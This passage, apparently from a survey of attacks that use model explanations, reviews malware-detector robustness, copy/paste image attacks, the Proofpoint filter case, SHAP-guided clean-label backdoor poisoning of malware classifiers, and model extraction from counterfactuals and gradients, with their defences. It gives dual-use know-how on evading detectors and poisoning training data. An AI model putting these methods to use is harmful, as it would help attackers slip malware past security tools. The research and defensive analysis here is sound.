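Robustness tests support the same conclusion. Perasso and colleagues score each network by subtracting the irrelevant regions' share from the code's share, which puts MalConv slightly ahead of BBDnn, at 0.29 to 0.25. But in *EXE-Bench* (2026), Ponte, Gibert and colleagues trained 30 malware detectors on the same data and attacked them with changes ranging from a rewritten DOS header to megabytes of inserted content. On a robustness scale from 0 to 1, MalConv scored 0.18 and BBDnn 0.79. Two networks are too few to establish a pattern, and the two studies used separately trained copies. BBDnn may also have scored higher partly because it reads only the first 100 kilobytes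 of a file, and much of the inserted content could fall after that point.

MalConv scored 0.99 on ordinary malware in the same benchmark, so its weakness showed only under attack. The most robust detector, at 0.80, used decision trees and features designed by experts. The benchmark left out transformers because they needed too much memory to train, although newer byte-based detectors increasingly use them, according to *Bytes to Threats* (2026). *Delphi Scanner* (2026) still lists shortcuts and deliberate manipulation of bytes among the problems of detectors that read raw programs.

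### Copy/paste attacks

In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) looked for model-wide weak points using a network's internal units instead of attributions. Each unit outputs a number, called its activation, that depends on the image. The researchers wanted to find ordinary photos that would make an image classifier give a particular wrong answer when pasted into another picture.

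The researchers first used an image generator to create artificial patches that pushed the network towards classifying pictures of one class as another. They recorded the activations these patches caused in one of the network's last layers, then searched about 265,000 natural images for those with the most similar activations. They excluded images the network already associated with the target class. They then tested the 300 closest matches on real pictures and kept 10.

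The method found working patches for all nine earlier copy/paste attacks known to the researchers, which people had designed partly by hand. It also found many new ones. For instance, adding a cat to a picture of an envelope tended to make the network label it "carton". Casper and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the training photos, which would make it a shortcut. Other failures, such as the network's tendency to treat parallel lines as a spatula, seem to come from how it represents images.

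When the network already tended to confuse the two classes, 6.9% of the selected patches worked at least half the time. The researchers also tested patches cut from photos of the target class itself, and 10.4% of those did. Patches from unrelated images were therefore about two thirds as likely to work that often as patches from the target class. This comparison doesn't show how much the activations helped, though. Measuring that would require putting 300 randomly chosen images through the same final test.

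The attack was much weaker between unrelated classes. When the researchers tried to make the network classify clothing as traffic objects, only one patch in 1,000 worked at least half the time. About half of the patches fooled the network on at least one picture, so most of the patches that worked exploited weak points of particular images rather than of the whole class.

### The Proofpoint email filter

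A model-wide weak point in a spam filter might be a word that improves the score of almost any email. Researchers looked for such weak points in the commercial product Proofpoint Email Protection. According to NIST's entry for the official vulnerability number they received, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the filter's scores appeared in email headers. An outsider could collect the scores, train a copy of the model, and use the copy to learn how to write emails that scored better. The vulnerability database AVID (2023) records that the researchers used what they learned to get past the live system.

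Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) describes a much smaller problem, with a low severity of 3.7 out of 10. The company said the copied score was an intermediate one that the product didn't use directly to block spam, and that the engine behind it had no role in detecting malware. Most customers also used a second engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient.

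Proofpoint had an interest in playing the problem down, but its technical objections are reasonable. A weak point learned from a copy is useful only while the original stays the same, and Proofpoint says it updated its spam rules every five minutes. The case is good evidence that outsiders can learn about a deployed filter's general weaknesses from the scores it gives out, but weaker evidence that spammers could have relied on those weaknesses for long. Proofpoint advised customers to block messages to invalid recipients, because bounce messages could carry the scores back to the sender. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers.

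### Confirming that a feature is a shortcut

A large attribution on a strange feature is only a reason to suspect a shortcut. Confirming this requires evidence both that the model depends on the feature and that the feature is irrelevant to the task.

One can test whether a model relies on a feature by changing the feature and observing the model's output. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) define a score for this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They take inputs that lack the suspected feature and that the model doesn't assign to the class associated with it, add the feature, and measure the share that switch to that class. They treat a model as relying on the feature if the share is above 85%, and as not relying on it if the share is below 10%.

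This test can't show that a feature is irrelevant, because relevant features should change the answer too. For example, adding a horse to a photo of a field should change the answer to "horse". Adebayo and colleagues say that judging irrelevance ultimately requires expertise in the subject.

The horse tag passes both tests easily. MalConv's use of headers is harder to judge. The COFF and optional headers contain real information about a program, and the expert-designed features in the most robust detector in EXE-Bench include header data, so weight on these headers isn't necessarily a mistake. The DOS header is mostly irrelevant, but Demetrio and colleagues changed it to bytes optimised against MalConv. This shows that the network is fragile there, but not that ordinary DOS headers helped it tell malware from benign programs during training. The researchers also say that most of the DOS header's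 bytes are the same in every Windows program.

A cleaner test would replace the DOS header of otherwise unmodified malware with one from an ordinary benign program and check whether MalConv's classification changed. The proposed defence of replacing every DOS header makes nearly the same change, so a defender should run this test before adopting that defence.

### When attributions miss a shortcut

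Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether attributions reveal known shortcuts. They trained image classifiers on X-rays and dog photos after adding an artificial signal to one class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They confirmed that the models relied on the signals, then applied four attribution methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

All four methods could highlight the tag if the researchers applied them to images that contained it, but none reliably revealed the blur. This makes sense because a heatmap shows where the model finds evidence but not what that evidence is. If the heatmap highlights the background, the model could be using the blur, the scenery or something else.

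The methods also flagged shortcuts that models weren't using. For dog photos with a tag, the researchers compared Integrated Gradients heatmaps with an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. The similarity was 0.79 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.77 for one that didn't. These scores warrant some caution. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) found that the same similarity measure could give random heatmaps a score of 0.965.

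In a user study that doesn't depend on that measure, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, people didn't clearly reject the flawed models, whichever type of explanation they saw. With a warning, only people who used a method that tests for a concept named in advance rejected them, while people who saw heatmaps did not.

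Cardozo and colleagues think the problem lies partly with the people reading the explanations. Using images of simple shapes, they trained 100 models with a given shortcut and 100 without it, then trained another classifier to tell the two groups apart from their heatmaps. It classified 72% to 83% of heatmaps from unseen models correctly, depending on the shortcut, compared with 50% for guessing. The heatmaps therefore contained useful information that people often couldn't see. But the classifier had learned from models with the same shortcut, and a defender can't train such models without knowing what the shortcut is.

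## Backdoors planted where attributions show weak evidence

The source tag in the horse photos got into the training data by accident, but an attacker who can add training samples can plant a similar pattern deliberately. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker puts a pattern in some training samples so that the model learns to associate it with one class. Later, the attacker adds the same pattern to any input they want the model to assign to that class. Unlike an evasion attack, which exploits a weak point the trained model already has, poisoning creates a new one.

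Suppose the toy detector also reads a fourth measurement, x4, which is 0 in nearly every program and has a weight of 0. Setting x4 to 1 in a malicious program doesn't change its score. The attacker then contributes harmless programs with x4 = 1 to the training data for the next version, and the retrained detector gives x4 a weight of −6. The program at (6, 0.5, 0) still scores 1 with x4 = 0, but with x4 = 1 it scores −5 and is classified as benign. Any other malware that scored 6 or less also passes with x4 = 1. Ordinary programs have x4 = 0 and get the same scores as before, so an accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem.

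### Poisoning without changing labels

Severi, Meyer and colleagues used SHAP to design such patterns in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020, presented at USENIX Security 2021). Security companies often train detectors on files from platforms that accept submissions from anyone, including attackers. The platforms label each file by running several antivirus engines on it, and an attacker can't control what those engines decide. The attacker therefore submits harmless programs that carry the pattern, and the engines correctly label them harmless. Checking the labels won't expose this kind of attack, known as a clean-label attack, because the labels are correct.

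The rest of the training data can counteract the poisoned samples. If thousands of malicious programs already had the pattern, a model couldn't treat it as a sign of harmlessness without misclassifying them. Severi and colleagues used SHAP to look for places where the other data would do little to counteract the poisoned samples.

The researchers add up each feature's SHAP values over all the samples. A large negative total means, on their reading, that the feature mostly serves as evidence for the benign class. They read a total near zero as a sign of low confidence. This suggests two strategies:

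- **Overwhelming weak evidence.** The attacker picks the most influential features, ignoring the direction of their influence, and gives each one a value that is rare or has a small total of absolute SHAP values.
- **Blending into strong evidence.** The attacker builds the pattern from benign-leaning features and values that already occur together in real harmless programs.

### How well the attacks worked

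The main experiments used EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled training samples of Windows programs, half of them malicious. The attacker knew all 2,351 features, had access to the training data and the model, and could set features freely to values found in harmless samples. The two detectors were a decision-tree model and a neural network. Poisoned samples made up 1% of the training data. The table shows the share of malware carrying the pattern that each detector still caught, counting only malware that the clean detector had recognised.

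| Detector and size of pattern | Overwhelming, rare values | Overwhelming, small SHAP totals | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, 8 features | 14.9% | 2.8% | 23.7% |
| Trees, 16 features | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| Neural network, 16 features | 33.5% | 36.8% | 11.1% |
| Neural network, 32 features | 12.1% | 20.4% | 5.1% |

Accuracy on ordinary programs hardly changed. Poisoning more of the training data didn't always help the attacker. In an attack on the neural network that used 16 features and small SHAP totals, the detector caught 21% of the malware when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned and 54% when 2% was.

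Weaker attackers were less successful. When Severi and colleagues changed only 17 features that they could alter in working programs, and computed the SHAP values on a different model from the target, the trees still caught 55% of the malware and the neural network caught 57%. In smaller tests on other file types, a detector of malicious PDFs caught 21% when 1.5% of the training data was poisoned, and a detector of malicious Android apps caught 43% when 2% was poisoned.

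They also tested real Windows files. Every harmless program they managed to alter kept its benign label, and 61% to 66% of the altered malware stayed malicious. The attack therefore works on some real files, but not all.

The study has no control with randomly chosen features, so it doesn't show how much explanations helped the attack as a whole. But the two overwhelming columns differ only in how the attacker chose the values, using SHAP in one and rarity in the other. Against the trees, SHAP worked better than rarity with 8 features but worse with 4, when the detector caught 40% of the malware with SHAP and 31% with rarity. SHAP also did slightly worse against the neural network.

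### What a total near zero means

Severi and colleagues write that SHAP values can be interpreted as approximating "the confidence of the decision boundary along each feature dimension". Strictly speaking, confidence is a property of a prediction, not a boundary. It is high when the score is far from the threshold, and SHAP values don't measure how far a feature has to move to reach the threshold. Large effects can also cancel when SHAP values are summed or averaged over many programs. If the SHAP value of x3 averages +5 for malware and −5 for an equal number of benign programs, the total is 0, even though x3 separates the classes well.

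The same thing happens to every feature of a linear model if the baseline is the set of programs being added up. With n programs, the total for feature i is

Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) = wᵢ(Σxᵢ − n·bᵢ) = 0,

because bᵢ is the mean of xᵢ over those same programs. A total near zero therefore says nothing about the weight. The totals are more informative if the sum covers only one class, or if the model has interactions between features, but a small total still doesn't establish weak evidence.

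Severi and colleagues acknowledge that a feature with a total near zero may still be important. Their overwhelming strategy avoids cancellation between programs by adding up absolute values. However, effects can also cancel inside a single SHAP value, because it averages over the orders in which features can be added. For example, suppose the score is 5·x1·(1 − 2·x2), the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). Changing x1 from 0 to 1 raises the score by 5 if x2 is still 0 and lowers it by 5 if x2 is already 1, so the SHAP value of x1 is 0. Yet resetting x1 to 0 in the actual input would raise the score from −5 to 0.

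Selecting for small totals of absolute SHAP values also tends to favor rare feature values. A value that occurs in two programs, with an average absolute SHAP value of 0.1, has a total of 0.2, while one that occurs in 1,000 programs, with an average of 0.01, has a total of 10. The selection rule includes a penalty for rarity, but if it counts programs, the penalty is 1 divided by the number of programs containing the value, which is only 0.5 for the rare value. The rule therefore selects the rare value over the common one, even though the rare value's average effect is ten times as large.

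One of the study's results also counts against the low-confidence reading. The clean neural network often misclassified harmless programs as malicious when they carried a pattern from the overwhelming strategy. If the chosen values had been weak evidence, adding them should have made little difference. Each value may have looked weak by itself, but the combination was strong evidence of malware to the network, perhaps because its training data contained nothing similar.

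*Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) found that a pattern's effectiveness depended far more on lying in a low-density region, where there are few training samples, than on having features that leaned benign. A model can change its answer in a nearly empty region without making many errors elsewhere. The paper's attack chose patterns using statistics of the data, and detectors caught almost none of the malware carrying them even when only 0.01% of the benign class was poisoned. Which samples were poisoned mattered more than how many, which may help explain why extra poison sometimes weakened the 2021 attack.

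Severi and colleagues recognised that sparse regions matter, and one of their methods looks for them directly. Their claim that SHAP is needed to find these regions is doubtful.

### Whether poisoning created the weak point

In the toy example, the pattern had no effect before the attacker poisoned the data. But Tian and colleagues point out that the patterns in the 2021 study use influential features and so partly work as evasion attacks even without poisoning.

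In one example from *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems* (2022), an unpoisoned detector caught only 3.57% of the malware carrying the pattern, almost the same as the 3.42% reported with poisoning. If the two figures come from comparable setups, poisoning had almost no effect in that test. But this can't be true of every pattern, because the clean neural network associated some of them with malware, and poisoning had to reverse that association.

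The simplest way to measure the effect of the poisoning is to add the pattern to malware, run the modified files through both a clean and a poisoned detector, and compare the detection rates. Severi and colleagues counted only malware that the clean detector had recognised, but it is unclear from their description whether that detector would still have recognised the files with the pattern added.

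### Filters that remove poisoned samples

A defender can try to remove the poison before training. Severi and colleagues tried three filters, each using the 32 most important features. HDBSCAN groups samples into dense clusters, because samples that share a pattern should be close together. The spectral signatures filter scores each sample by how far it lies along the main direction of variation and removes the top 15%. Isolation Forest identifies samples that are easy to separate from the rest.

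The table shows how many samples each filter removed from the tree detector's training data, which contained 6,000 poisoned samples among roughly 300,000 benign ones. The attacker could change only the 17 features.

| Filter | Poison removed, rare values | Clean samples removed, rare values | Poison removed, blending | Clean samples removed, blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN | 3,825 | 102,251 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
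| Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 328 | 45,000 |
| Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 204 | 8,927 |

Isolation Forest caught every sample with the rare-value pattern and removed about 4% of the clean ones. It succeeded because the overwhelming strategy chooses each value separately. After three or four features, no natural program had the same combination, so the poisoned samples stood out. However, the filter needed the reduced set of features and found only about 1% of the poisoned samples on the full set.

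None of the filters did much better against blending than removing samples at random. Isolation Forest removed about 3% of both the poisoned and the clean samples, and the other two removed a smaller share of the poisoned samples than of the clean ones. Hundreds or thousands of real programs can share a blended pattern, so it doesn't look unusual. But blending was also much less effective than using rare values in this setting. The poisoned trees still caught 83% of the malware with blending, compared with 59% with rare values.

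*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results, except that an attacker has to give up less effectiveness. The researchers kept the pattern's features fixed and varied only the rule for choosing their values. They poisoned 1% of the training data for tree-based detectors, choosing harmless programs that resembled malware. The table gives the attack's success rate before filtering and the share of poisoned samples that Isolation Forest caught.

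| Rule for choosing values | Uses SHAP for the values | EMBER 2018: success / caught | EMBER 2024: success / caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | No | 98% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| Small SHAP totals | Yes | 99% / 99.7% | 99% / 100% |
| Blending | Yes | 87% / 0% | 72% / 3% |
| Small SHAP values that occur together | Yes | 79% / 1% | 99% / 10% |
| Fixed position in the range of values | No | 94% / 6% | 93% / 29% |

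SHAP added almost nothing to the success rate, because rare values did just as well. It may have helped the attacker avoid detection on the 2024 data, where the rule that combined SHAP with co-occurrence succeeded more often and was caught less often than the fixed-position rule. On the 2018 data, the fixed-position rule succeeded more often but was also caught slightly more often. Utomo and colleagues tried three positions for that rule and reported the best one in the main tables, which somewhat overstate its performance as a result. They also changed only feature values, not actual programs.

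The choice of which programs to poison mattered more than SHAP did. With randomly chosen harmless programs, the success rate for rare values on EMBER 2024 was only 16%. A likely reason is that a model learns little from samples it already classifies confidently. If the toy score s were trained with the usual logistic loss, a harmless program's effect on the score's update would be proportional to 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the model's estimated probability that the program is malware. This is about 0.0009 for an average program with a score of −7 and 0.27 for a harmless program with a score of −1, so the second program has about 300 times the effect.

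### Cleaning the training data with SHAP

SHAP can also help a defender find what the poisoned samples have in common. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Make Data Reliable*, designed a method called MDR that works as follows:

1. Remove features that hardly vary, and use SHAP with a surrogate model to list the feature values in each sample that push strongly towards "benign".
2. Count how many of these values each pair of samples shares, and use the counts to divide the samples into groups.
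3. Take the values that hold each group together, insert them into the feature records of known malware, and see how far the model's malware score falls. The group that lowers it most is suspicious.
4. Within that group, look for the combination of values that is most overrepresented compared with the other samples, and remove every sample that contains it.

The third step is important because many harmless programs share benign-looking values for innocent reasons, such as using the same compiler. MDR uses SHAP to narrow the search, then tests whether the shared values can make malware look harmless. This also gives it a chance against blended patterns, which Isolation Forest misses because they aren't unusual.

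*Make Data Reliable* reports that MDR removed more than 99% of the poisoned samples and less than 0.1% of the clean ones. The tests covered EMBER and the PDF data, with patterns from both of Severi and colleagues' strategies. MDR did much better than the earlier filters, but the attacks predated it and so weren't designed to evade it. MDR relies on the pattern leaning strongly benign and on many poisoned samples sharing it. An attack that needs only a few poisoned samples leaves fewer for MDR to group, and Utomo and colleagues didn't test MDR against their newer patterns.

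Other defences get good results without SHAP. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, rank features with a decision tree and cluster the benign samples on the most important ones. They start training on the largest cluster, which they assume is clean, and gradually add the clusters that are easiest for the model to classify. Discarding the most suspicious clusters reduced the success rate of the blending attack from 49% to 1.5% when 4% of the data was poisoned, and that of the overwhelming attacks from 99% to 7%.

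The resulting detector raised false alarms on 2.0% to 2.4% of harmless programs. This rate can't be compared directly with MDR's 0.1%, which is the share of clean training samples removed by mistake. The researchers also tried keeping the suspicious samples and replacing their most important values, but this sometimes helped the attack. With 0.5% poison, the blending attack's success rate rose from 4% to 20%. They note that an attacker could mix important and unimportant features to make clustering harder, though this would probably make the attack less effective.

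One of the latest examples of explanation-based cleaning concerns network traffic rather than malware files. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) multiply each feature's value by the local slope of the network's output before its final activation. They then cluster the samples by these contributions, compare each cluster's averages with those of the largest cluster, and flag as suspect any feature whose contribution differs sharply. In their experiments, the method worked when 1% of the samples contained the backdoor.

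This problem is easier in one respect, because the attacker in their study also flips the labels of poisoned samples from malicious to benign. Training then strongly favours relying on the pattern, since nothing else explains the wrong labels. Clean-label samples would have been classified as benign anyway, so their contributions may stand out less. Høyheim and colleagues also leave the final judgement to an expert in the field, because an accidental bias in the data can produce the same kind of cluster as a planted backdoor.

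## Copying a model from the explanations it releases

Many of the attacks described so far are easiest for someone who has the model or a good substitute. A company that sells a classifier's decisions usually runs the model on its own servers and shows customers only the answers. An outsider can still send inputs, collect the answers and use them to train a surrogate model that imitates the original. Researchers call this model extraction. It works without explanations, as the copied Proofpoint filter showed, but explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries needed.

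### Hidden parameters and a visible boundary

A service can hide its model's parameters and still reveal a lot through its explanations, so the terms "white-box" and "black-box" don't describe this situation well. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, therefore recommends stating separately what an attacker knows about the model and what the service returns.

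Suppose the toy detector's owner keeps the numbers 1, 4, 5 and −7 secret but returns the nearest counterfactual under straight-line distance with every decision. From the answer for the program at (6, 0.5, 0), about (5.976, 0.405, −0.119), an attacker can work out the detector's whole boundary, the plane x1 + 4·x2 + 5·x3 = 7, as shown earlier. The original program's label shows which side is malicious, so the attacker can now predict every label the detector will give. The attacker still doesn't know the scores, because a detector with the numbers 2, 8, 10 and −14 would have the same boundary.

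Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that one counterfactual is enough for any linear classifier if the distance measure is smooth, as L2 is. Under L1 or L∞, their method normally takes p + 1 counterfactuals for a model with p features. The nearest L1 counterfactual to the toy program changes only x3, which shows that no other feature has a larger weight but not what the other weights are. The attacker can then ask about three more inputs:

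| Input | Nearest L1 counterfactual |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1.2) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0.6) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1.4) |

The detector's boundary is the only plane that passes through all three counterfactuals. These proofs assume that the service always finds the exact nearest counterfactual and that features can take any value. Real services often don't meet these assumptions.

### Gradient explanations

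Some services explain a decision with the gradient of the model's output, often drawn as a heatmap. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, point out that the gradient of a linear score is its list of weights. For the toy detector, one query returns the weights (1, 4, 5), and the score of 1 then gives the constant, −7.

Reporting a probability instead of the score does little to protect the weights. If the detector converts its score with the usual logistic function, the toy program's probability of being malware is p = 0.731. The gradient is then the weights multiplied by p(1 − p), or about (0.197, 0.786, 0.983). Anyone who sees p can calculate that p(1 − p) is about 0.197 and divide the gradient by it to recover the weights.

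Milli and colleagues extend this to neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output 0 up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line. The gradient of such a network stays constant until the input crosses one of these thresholds, then jumps by an amount that reveals the unit's weights, except for their sign. Their algorithm searches along a random line for the jumps, then solves linear equations to find the signs. With h hidden units, the number of queries grows in proportion to h·log h, however many features the input has. The proof requires the units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, so the network can't have more hidden units than inputs.

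For larger networks, the researchers trained a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its predictions. On handwritten digits, the copy of a convolutional network needed 10 queries with gradients to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 with predictions alone. On small colour photographs, copying a similar network took 100 queries instead of 10,000. Gradients helped less with two bigger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, reducing the number of queries about tenfold. They made very little difference when the researchers used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

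This experiment measures fairly directly how much explanations help the attacker, since both copies learned from the same kinds of images and differed mainly in whether they saw gradients. However, a gradient for a digit image contains 784 numbers, one per pixel, so ten gradients contain 7,840. The attacker needs fewer requests, which a service can count and charge for, but doesn't necessarily need less information.

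The networks in that study are small by current standards. A later attack, MEGEX, assumes the attacker has no real images and must generate the queries. According to Oksuz and colleagues' 2026 review, MEGEX copied a classifier of colour photographs to 81% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million for a similar attack without gradients. Even 2.5 million queries would be expensive and hard to hide.

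### Copies trained on counterfactuals

*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) describes an attack that uses counterfactuals as additional training examples. The attacker sends the model an input, receives its decision and a counterfactual with the opposite decision, and trains the copy on both examples. One target was a neural network trained on the Adult dataset of US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The table shows how often the copy and the original agreed on new records.

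| What the attacker knows about the data | Agreement after 100 queries | Agreement after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| The full distribution | 89% | 94–95% |
| How each feature is distributed by itself | 86% | 93–94% |
| Only the possible values | 82% | 84–86% |

For comparison, the researchers trained a copy on 8,059 predictions without counterfactuals, and it agreed with the original only 81% of the time. They conclude that even an attacker who knows nothing about the distribution does better with counterfactuals than a well-informed attacker with eight times as many labels. But this comparison copy was probably poor. It classified people's incomes correctly 76% of the time, and about 76% of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so it may have put nearly everyone in that group. A copy that agrees with the original 93% of the time is still useful, but the experiment doesn't show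 how close a better-trained copy could have come to that figure without counterfactuals.

Training on inputs and counterfactuals together can also put the copy's boundary in the wrong place, a problem Wang and colleagues designed DualCF to fix. Suppose a model with one feature has its boundary at 0. The attacker sends the value 10 and gets back −0.1. A copy trained on these two points will tend to put its boundary halfway between them, near 5. With DualCF, the attacker also sends the counterfactual back to the service and gets a counterfactual for it, which might be 0.1. A copy trained on −0.1 and 0.1 puts its boundary close to 0.

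In tests on five datasets, copies made with DualCF agreed with the original model more often than copies made with earlier methods when queries were scarce, and the gap narrowed as queries increased. DualCF makes two requests for every starting input, so if the comparison counts only starting inputs, its advantage is smaller than it appears.

### Exact copies of decision trees

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, recover decision trees without any error. A decision tree repeatedly compares one feature with a threshold, so its boundary consists of flat pieces at right angles to the axes. The attack works like this:

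1. Ask about the centre of a region, and request the nearest counterfactual inside that region.
2. Every feature that the counterfactual changes reveals a threshold. Divide the region there.
3. Repeat for each part, until the service finds no counterfactual. The whole of that part then has one label.

In the paper's example, two features range from 0 to 1. The service returns (0.5, 0.4) for a query at (0.5, 0.5), so the tree has a threshold at x2 = 0.4. A later query in the upper part reveals another threshold at x1 = 0.7.

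The method also works for random forests, because a single tree can represent any forest's decisions. It needed far fewer queries than PathFinding, an older exact attack on decision trees. PathFinding also requires the service to reveal which leaf of the tree each input reached. In the worst case, the number of queries the newer method needs grows with the product of the numbers of thresholds on each feature. A model with ten thresholds on each of five features could take about 320,000 queries.

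The attack depends on a service that finds the exact nearest counterfactual within any region the attacker specifies. A lender that lets applicants say which changes they could realistically make would come close to this. But when Khouna and colleagues tested two other attacks, DualCF and Aïvodji and colleagues' method, both made better copies from approximate counterfactuals than from exact ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied.

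### SHAP and LIME as guides to where to query

An attacker can use SHAP values to choose which inputs to query next, even though the values don't locate the decision boundary. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) starts from a few real samples of each class. For each sample, the attack requests a label and an explanation, changes the highest-ranked features, and submits the altered versions to the model. It then trains a copy on all the labels collected.

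With SHAP, the attacker has to choose how far to move each feature. LIME gives more guidance because its explanations include an interval for each feature. In one example from a crop dataset, the attack changed humidity from 91.71 to 88.49, just past the end of LIME's interval. The researchers call the ends of these intervals decision boundaries, but by default LIME's software for tabular data takes them from the quartiles of the training data, so the classifier's answer doesn't necessarily change there.

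A copy of a logistic regression on breast cancer data agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs after 100 queries. A copy of a decision tree trained on the Adult data reached 93.7% agreement after 1,000 queries. A published run of PathFinding took 18,323 queries, but that attack continues until it has recovered the whole tree. More importantly, the study has no control that changes randomly chosen features. *Cutpurse* included a control and found almost no average benefit from SHAP rankings, so the good results above may come mostly from sending varied queries near real samples.

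The attack fails on images when it uses attributions for single pixels. No pixel matters much more than the others, so ranking pixels by attribution doesn't usefully guide the attacker. Choosing whole regions instead might work better.

Attributions can also help in training the copy. In 2022, Yan and colleagues trained a copy to reproduce the original's attributions and predictions. Accuracy rose by 1.25 and 1.53 percentage points on two easy image datasets, and by 9.25 and 7.45 points on two harder ones. In their 2026 review, Oksuz and colleagues consider this one of the cleaner measurements of the gain from explanations.

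### Five ways to obtain an explanation

So far the attacker has mostly received explanations from the service itself. The 2026 review distinguishes five routes:

- **Target-released:** the service explains its answer to the attacker's own query.
- **Attacker-derived:** the attacker works out an explanation from the service's predictions, or from a surrogate model.
- **Secondary disclosure:** someone shares, leaks or steals an explanation that the service produced for another person.
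- **Privileged access:** the attacker can use the owner's tools for training or debugging the model.
- **Released global artifact:** the owner publishes a simpler model that approximates the original everywhere.

If a company switches explanations off to protect its model but still returns exact scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time. Milli and colleagues use this method to adapt their algorithm to services that return only scores, but the number of queries it needs then grows with the number of features.

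Estimating gradients from predictions can take too many queries to be worthwhile. One gradient for a digit image takes 785 queries, so ten would take 7,850. In the digit experiment, 1,000 ordinary predictions were enough to match the accuracy reached with ten gradients. Copying the model would therefore have taken more queries if the service had not returned gradients directly.

An explanation computed from predictions contains no information beyond those predictions, though it may help an attacker use them better. The 2026 review describes a study of image classifiers in which explanations that attackers computed themselves helped them copy the model, though less than released explanations did. To prevent this, a service would have to restrict its predictions as well as its explanations, for example by returning labels without scores. Almost all the evidence concerns tabular data and images,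 and the review found little mature work on text or language models.

Explanations can also expose personal data. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. An attack by Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel uses the distance from a record to its counterfactual. The review reports that it identified 5.13% of the training records in one home-loan dataset while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. In several other tests it did little better than guessing. A leaked explanation can also reveal data about the person whose case it explains, even if that person's record was not in the training set. In the toy detector, anyone who knows that x1 has a weight of 1 and a baseline of 0 can tell from its SHAP value of 6 that x1 was 6.

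### From a copy to an evasion attack

A copy gives the attacker white-box access to a model that behaves like the target. The attacker can compute gradients, rank features and test thousands of changes without querying the real service, then submit only the most promising input. With an exact copy of the toy detector, the attacker would find that lowering every feature by 0.1 is enough to change the classification, and the same change would work on the original the first time.

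Suppose the copy is slightly wrong, with weights of 1, 3.5 and 5.5 and the same constant of −7. The copy gives the program a score of 0.75, so lowering every feature by 0.075 gets the program past the copy. On the original, the same change lowers the score only from 1 to 0.25, and the detector still labels the program malicious. The attacker can allow for such errors by lowering the features more than the copy requires, and here lowering each by 0.1 would be enough. Making this larger change often takes less work than perfecting the copy.

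High agreement on ordinary inputs doesn't guarantee a good copy of the boundary. If x3 is 0 in nearly all test programs, a copy that ignores x3 will agree with the original almost every time. An attacker who relied on that copy would miss the easiest way past the detector. Khouna and colleagues partly address this by also measuring agreement on inputs drawn evenly from the whole range of possible values, including combinations that rarely occur in real data.

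Aïvodji and colleagues say that copying a model is often a first step towards finding adversarial examples, but they didn't test whether attacks on their copies worked on the originals. The other extraction experiments described here also measure accuracy or agreement, not evasion. The Proofpoint case is more direct evidence that a copy can help someone get past a live filter, but that copy was built from scores rather than explanations.

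An attacker who receives exact counterfactuals may not need a copy of the model, since each counterfactual is already an input at the decision boundary. A copy is useful when the counterfactual isn't feasible, for example because it changes a feature the attacker can't control. It also helps an attacker who has many inputs to disguise or wants to avoid sending suspicious queries.

### Limits on what a service releases

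Adding noise to explanations has given little protection in published tests. Milli and colleagues tried SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many slightly altered copies of the input, and found practically no difference in how fast they could copy a model. For a linear model this is unavoidable, because the gradient is the same at every input.

Oksuz and colleagues added random noise to the ends of LIME's intervals, but this improved the copies because it sent the attack to more varied inputs, which made a better training set. Stronger noise could stop the attack, but it also produced impossible values, so it harmed honest users more than the attacker. The researchers expect noise on SHAP values to fail as well, but did not test this. To work, the noise would have to change which features rank highest, which could mislead the people the explanation was meant for.

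Differential privacy is a more principled way to add noise, because it limits how much any one training record can affect what a model or explanation reveals. Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, built it into a network that generates counterfactuals. According to the 2026 review, the private counterfactuals reduced the copies' agreement with the original towards the level that an attacker could reach without counterfactuals, while remaining partly useful as advice. The formal guarantee covers training records, not the secrecy of the model, so copying became harder only as a side effect, and an attacker could still train a copy on the predictions. Applicants are worse off if noisier advice asks them to change more than they need to, or if they follow it and the lender still rejects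 them.

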